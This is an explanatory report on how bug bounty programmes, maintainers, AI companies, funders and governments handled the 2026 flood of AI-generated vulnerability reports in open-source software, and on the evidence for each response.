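The Internet Bug Bounty, which HackerOne runs with money from large software companies, has paid over $1.5 million since 2012 to people who reported flaws in open-source software. CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026) reported on 3 April that HackerOne had stopped taking submissions, so the launch of Mythos Preview four days later can't have been the reason. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, 80% of the money had gone to finding flaws and 20%, or about $300,000 over fourteen years, to fixing them. HackerOne thought the balance had to change now that AI made flaws easier to find.

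Since 2016, Node.js had used this programme to pay people who reported vulnerabilities. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that volunteers run the project and it has no budget for rewards, so its own bounty stopped too. Its security team still does all the work of accepting and triaging reports, but the people who submit them are no longer paid.

TYPO3, a system for managing websites, ended its public bug bounty on 9 September. In May it had already stopped paying for reports of flaws in extensions, and the project said its 2026 bounty budget was gone by September. Projects usually pay only for reports they accept, so TYPO3 was probably receiving many valid ones.

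On 1 October, Google suspended the bounty programme that paid between $100 and $31,337 for flaws found in its own open-source projects. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google plans to redesign the programme and give an update in early 2027. In the meantime, it is directing people to its other bounties and to a programme that rewards patches.

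cURL's records don't show whether slop stopped there because the bounty ended or because AI models improved. Google's experience suggests that money does attract bad reports, since both projects were dealing with the same generation of models in 2026 but only Google was still paying. The comparison is shaky, though, because the two teams may define "valid" differently. About 85% of cURL's reports in 2026 didn't describe a vulnerability either, although half of those pointed to an ordinary bug.

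Google has also lowered its bug bounties for Chrome, raised some for Android, and begun to favour the kinds of Android flaw that AI tools find hardest, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. This makes sense for a company that can find the easier flaws itself, but few volunteer projects have that capacity.

Lbath and colleagues don't grade the ending of bounties. The best available evidence is still cURL's, where reports kept growing without any rewards.

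### Requiring proof with each report

Before suspending its programme, Google tightened the rules for submitting reports. From March, finders in some reward tiers had to show that the flaw could be reproduced in OSS-Fuzz or that the project had already merged their patch, which InfoWorld quotes as examples of the "higher-quality proof" Google wanted. Google's team was tired of AI-generated reports that invented a way to trigger a flaw or described bugs with little effect on security, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026).

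Half a year later, most automated reports were still invalid. The rule covered only some tiers, so this wasn't a full test of it. But a rule like this only gives the team a quick reason to reject bad reports. It can't stop people from sending them, and someone still has to open each one.

GitHub introduced a similar standard in May for flaws in its own platform. According to GitHub's *Raising the bar*, reports must include a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve, and people who use AI tools must check the results before sending them. Reports on topics GitHub has already excluded can lower the sender's reputation on HackerOne. Minor findings that lead to a change now earn branded merchandise instead of money.

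In July, GitHub split the programme into a public and a private scheme, having decided within about two months that the new standard wasn't enough. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) linked the split to the number of AI reports, while GitHub's own announcement, *Next chapter* (Cassell, 2026), presented it as a better experience for researchers.

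A demonstration saves time in checking whether a bug exists, but it helps less in judging whether the bug matters. GitHub often receives accurate reports of attacks that work only if the victim downloads a malicious project and runs its code. It doesn't count these as vulnerabilities, even with a perfect demonstration, because the user chose to trust the code. Maintainers of cURL and Kubernetes also found it slow to judge whether a bug matters.

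Some projects judge the sender as well as the report. Node.js has introduced a requirement based on Signal, HackerOne's measure of the quality of a person's past reports. This takes maintainers almost no effort. However, 70% of the credits in public vulnerability records in 2026 went to first-time finders, so a strict reputation rule could shut out many people with real findings.

Lbath and colleagues grade the evidence for requiring proof as weak. They found that Google's and GitHub's bounty programmes had adopted such rules, but that nobody had measured the effect. Either company could measure it fairly easily by publishing its confirmed rate and triage hours from before and after the change.

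### Scanning projects that ask for it

On 8 October Anthropic opened OSS Scanner, the service that sent cURL 45 findings a month later. People couldn't review the model's findings fast enough, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), so the service sends its reports without human review to maintainers who sign up. They get one batch first, then reports from repeated scans.

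Maintainers also get more control than under Anthropic's usual process. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that they can tell Anthropic which inputs to treat as hostile, how to rate severity and what kind of patch would be useful. They can pause the reports at any time. Unreviewed findings have no 90-day deadline, though one may start if Anthropic later validates the report.

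In return, the maintainers take over the checking. Pesoli and colleagues wanted to move this work from the project to the finder. The trade can still suit a team that knows its code well and would rather hear about flaws early than wait for a security firm to confirm them.

Before the launch, professional testers checked 97 findings from an early version of the scanner, all rated high or critical, in 48 projects. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but repeated known issues or other findings, and one was false. cURL's maintainers accepted only 5 of their 45 findings as vulnerabilities, but the scanner had rated 44 of those 45 low, so the two sets of findings differ almost entirely in severity rating. Together, the results suggest that maintainers should start with reports rated high or critical and can leave the rest.

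Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports, including the unreviewed ones, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He said an engineer can verify a report right away when it comes with a working exploit. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, wrote that OpenSSL's security inbox had gone from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70.

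According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service is for established, widely used projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. It doesn't help volunteers who have fallen behind, and Anthropic still sends reviewed reports to projects that never signed up. There are no figures yet on whether enrolled projects fix more flaws than others, and a fair comparison would be difficult because the projects that enrol already have time to spare.

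### Money and people

In March 2026, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million in grants through the Linux Foundation. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money, which is meant to help maintainers triage reports and fix flaws, according to the Atlantic Council. The sum is about eight times what the Internet Bug Bounty had paid out in total.

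The $12.5 million in grants would probably be enough to deal with nearly all of the 4,458 reports that Anthropic had without a recorded fix in November, if they had to cover only those. They come to about $2,800 per report, which pays for 11 to 28 hours of work at the $100 to $250 an hour that Pesoli and colleagues assume for an expert.

But Anthropic is only one source of vulnerability reports. For most of May, people sent more than 3,000 private reports a week through GitHub. If each took four hours, handling them would cost between $1.2 million and $3 million a week, and the grants would last four to ten weeks. Company employees already handle some of these reports, so this estimate overstates the need for grants. Even so, one round of grants this size could clear a backlog but couldn't cover the cost of handling a permanent rise in reports.

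Funding also leads to repairs only if someone qualified has time to do the work. Triage requires knowing the project, so a newcomer has to learn the code first, and a maintainer with a full-time job elsewhere can't always work more hours. The Linux kernel's security team hired a full-time developer to help with its list. That seems more useful than many small payments, but smaller projects would have to share such a developer.

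OpenAI has provided engineers as well as money, through the Patch the Planet programme, which Moon (2026) reported on in June in *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*. This is one of the few kinds of help with a measured result. Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for AI-written patches with human review as moderate, partly because of the programme's merge rate.

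Much larger sums have gone into coalitions of companies. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Project Lightwell in May, backed by $5 billion. In June, the software distributor Chainguard started Athena, the Linux Foundation announced Akrites, and a financial industry forum set up the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance. NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance followed in July. Poireault describes all five as attempts to speed up repairs, using AI for some of the work.

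Lightwell's $5 billion is 400 times the Linux Foundation grants, but the two sums pay for different things. A Red Hat engineer told Poireault that Lightwell's mission is to meet the needs of Red Hat's enterprise customers. Red Hat could do this by repairing the versions its customers use. If it also sends the fix back, the original project benefits, but its maintainers have another patch to review. Customers, like the volunteers, are looking for someone to do repairs. Chainguard's head of security said that banks had brought the company flaws they had found using AI and were "not equipped to fix".

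The coalitions were at most about four months old when Poireault described them in September, so it was too early to judge them by flaws fixed. Lbath and colleagues don't evaluate grants or coalitions. They advise funders to spend more on review, patches and backports than on finding more flaws, but they label this as their own deduction, which hasn't been tested against the records.

### Free tools from the AI Cyber Challenge

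DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest called the AI Cyber Challenge for systems that find and repair flaws automatically. Team Atlanta won in August 2025, ahead of Trail of Bits and the security company Theori. The resulting tools are open source, so maintainers can run them on their own code when they have time to deal with the results.

DARPA then offered the seven finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on real, widely used software. By March 2026, the finalists had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Linux, Android and SQLite, and DARPA had paid out $830,000, an average of $10,000 per vulnerability, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

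The payment rules were better suited to overloaded maintainers than those of an ordinary bounty. DARPA reviewed which projects the teams wanted to search, rewarded them for fixing flaws as well as finding them, and tracked how they dealt with maintainers. It also paid each team at most $10,000 per project, so no team could earn more by sending a single project a flood of reports. But Cybersecurity Dive doesn't report how many flaws were fixed, which would be the best test of these rules.

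These results came from experts running tools they had built themselves, and may be a poor guide to what a volunteer could do with the same software. In the contest, the systems searched for flaws that DARPA had planted and produced data for a scoring program. The teams had to adapt the systems to find natural flaws and write reports that people could read. Theori now also sells its system.

The teams say their tools cost much less to run than the large AI companies' products. An employee of Trail of Bits said a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on a search with Claude and get little for it. That estimate is probably near the high end, since Trail of Bits makes one of the competing tools and Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost under $20,000.

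Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for scanning one's own code as moderate, based on the jumps in fixes at Mozilla, Google and Microsoft. For projects with less money, OSS-Fuzz may be a better guide, because it is free and developers fixed most of its reports within 90 days. Teams that use a free scanner still have to work out which findings matter, so it mainly helps those with time for triage but no budget for searching.

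### Making unfixed flaws less dangerous

Some flaws will stay unfixed, so other measures are meant to reduce the number of flaws or limit what an attacker can do with them. The table gives the evidence Lbath and colleagues found for the main measures.

| Measure | Best measured result | Measured by | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20% in 2025 | Google, on its own product | Strong |
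| Smaller attack surface | Leaving unneeded parts out of the Linux kernel removed 50–85% of the code open to attack | Outside researchers | Moderate |
| Separating parts of a program | After Chrome isolated websites from each other, reports of bugs that cross between sites fell from 9 to 2 in six months | Google, on its own product | Moderate |
| Automatic updates | Half of vulnerable machines fixed after 27 days, compared with 41 for manual updates | Outside researchers | Moderate |
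| Automatic updates of software components | Projects accepted 65% of the security updates, and 3% broke the build | Outside researchers | Moderate |
| Machine-checked proofs written with AI | Proofs that 123 libraries can't crash in certain ways, for inputs of limited size | Anthropic | Weak |
| Isolating systems that get no updates | None | – | Weak |

Memory-safe languages very probably prevented many flaws. Google's figure for Android is memory-safety flaws as a share of all flaws, so it would also fall if other kinds became more common, but they would have had to become more than twelve times as common to explain the whole drop.

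Writing new components in safer languages, as Android's developers did, helps least with old code, which most of the new reports concern. The flaws that AI is now finding are often ten or more years old, and a volunteer who maintains an old C library would have to rewrite it to benefit.

Removing code is more realistic for a small team. Anthropic used Claude to remove a fifth of the code that an attacker can reach before logging in to OpenSSH, a program for controlling computers remotely. Linux developers deleted an old driver that kept attracting reports. Neither example shows that attacks fell, but deleted code can't generate reports, so removing code is one of the few measures in the table that also shorten the maintainers' queue.

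Most of the others depend on the people who install the software. In the Linux Foundation's survey of security teams, the most common reason for postponing a fix was fear of breaking something. The 3% in the table suggests that this fear may be somewhat exaggerated, at least for small component updates, although an update can also cause problems that appear only after the program is built. Most projects nevertheless kept using outdated components.

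The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice in May, in guidance on preparing for a "vulnerability patch wave", a large number of security updates arriving in a short time. Lbath and colleagues cite its recommendation to isolate systems that can't be patched. The grade here is weak because nobody has measured the benefit, but if a hospital can't update a device, it is still sensible to keep it off the internet.

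The grading also favours older measures. Strong evidence requires a second organisation or several years of data, and a measure invented in 2026 can't yet have the latter. The grades for AI-based defences are therefore low partly because those defences are new. The low grades are still a good reason not to rely on those defences alone.

### Who should pay

The Atlantic Council argues that AI companies should give open-source maintainers more infrastructure, guidance and direct help, because the companies' models are producing the flood of vulnerability reports. It also says the companies should not use open-source code as a testing ground to win business customers. It adds that helping maintainers would also protect the companies. In April, an attack on Axios, a widely used open-source library, affected a developer tool at OpenAI and could have let attackers misuse the certificate that identifies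 OpenAI's Mac software.

One objection is that the AI companies didn't write the flawed code. If reporting a flaw becomes expensive, they might search less or keep quiet about what they find, and attackers could still search. The grants and gifts so far have been voluntary, so maintainers can't count on them next year.

Companies that use the software have a different reason to pay, since they save the cost of writing it and suffer when it fails. Stenberg asks them to buy support contracts, and Node.js is looking for a bounty sponsor among the organisations that depend on it. But a company gets the fixed version whether or not it has paid, and cURL gained no new paying customers even when it closed its inbox in July. The money behind Lightwell suggests that businesses will pay for repairs when they get a service that others don't, but that service may do little for the volunteers who maintain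 the original code.

A government could get around this problem by using taxes to pay for something everyone uses. In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a planned clearing house that will receive reports of flaws and coordinate repairs for open-source software and critical infrastructure. According to the White House statement that Poireault quotes, it will use the government's "existing authorities and resources", so it may not bring new money. The Atlantic Council notes that the American institutions that track vulnerabilities already have large backlogs.

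Some finders may not want to send unpatched flaws to a government. The Department of Defense is due to take part in Gold Eagle, and it might want to keep some flaws secret to use for spying. Maintainers outside the United States would have particular reason to worry.

The case for making the finder pay seems strongest for checking reports. A company that scans thousands of projects decides how many reports to send, so it will send fewer bad ones if it has to pay for the checks. GitHub and Microsoft's pilot, which cut thousands of findings to 99, suggests that this is practical. But somebody has to write, release and backport the fix no matter who found the flaw. Users benefit most from that work, so it is more natural for them to pay for it.

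It is harder to say who should pay to check reports from the thousands of individuals who now search for flaws with ordinary AI tools. They can't fund a security firm to check their findings, and many will report only one flaw. A shared service could check the findings for them, but someone else would have to fund it.
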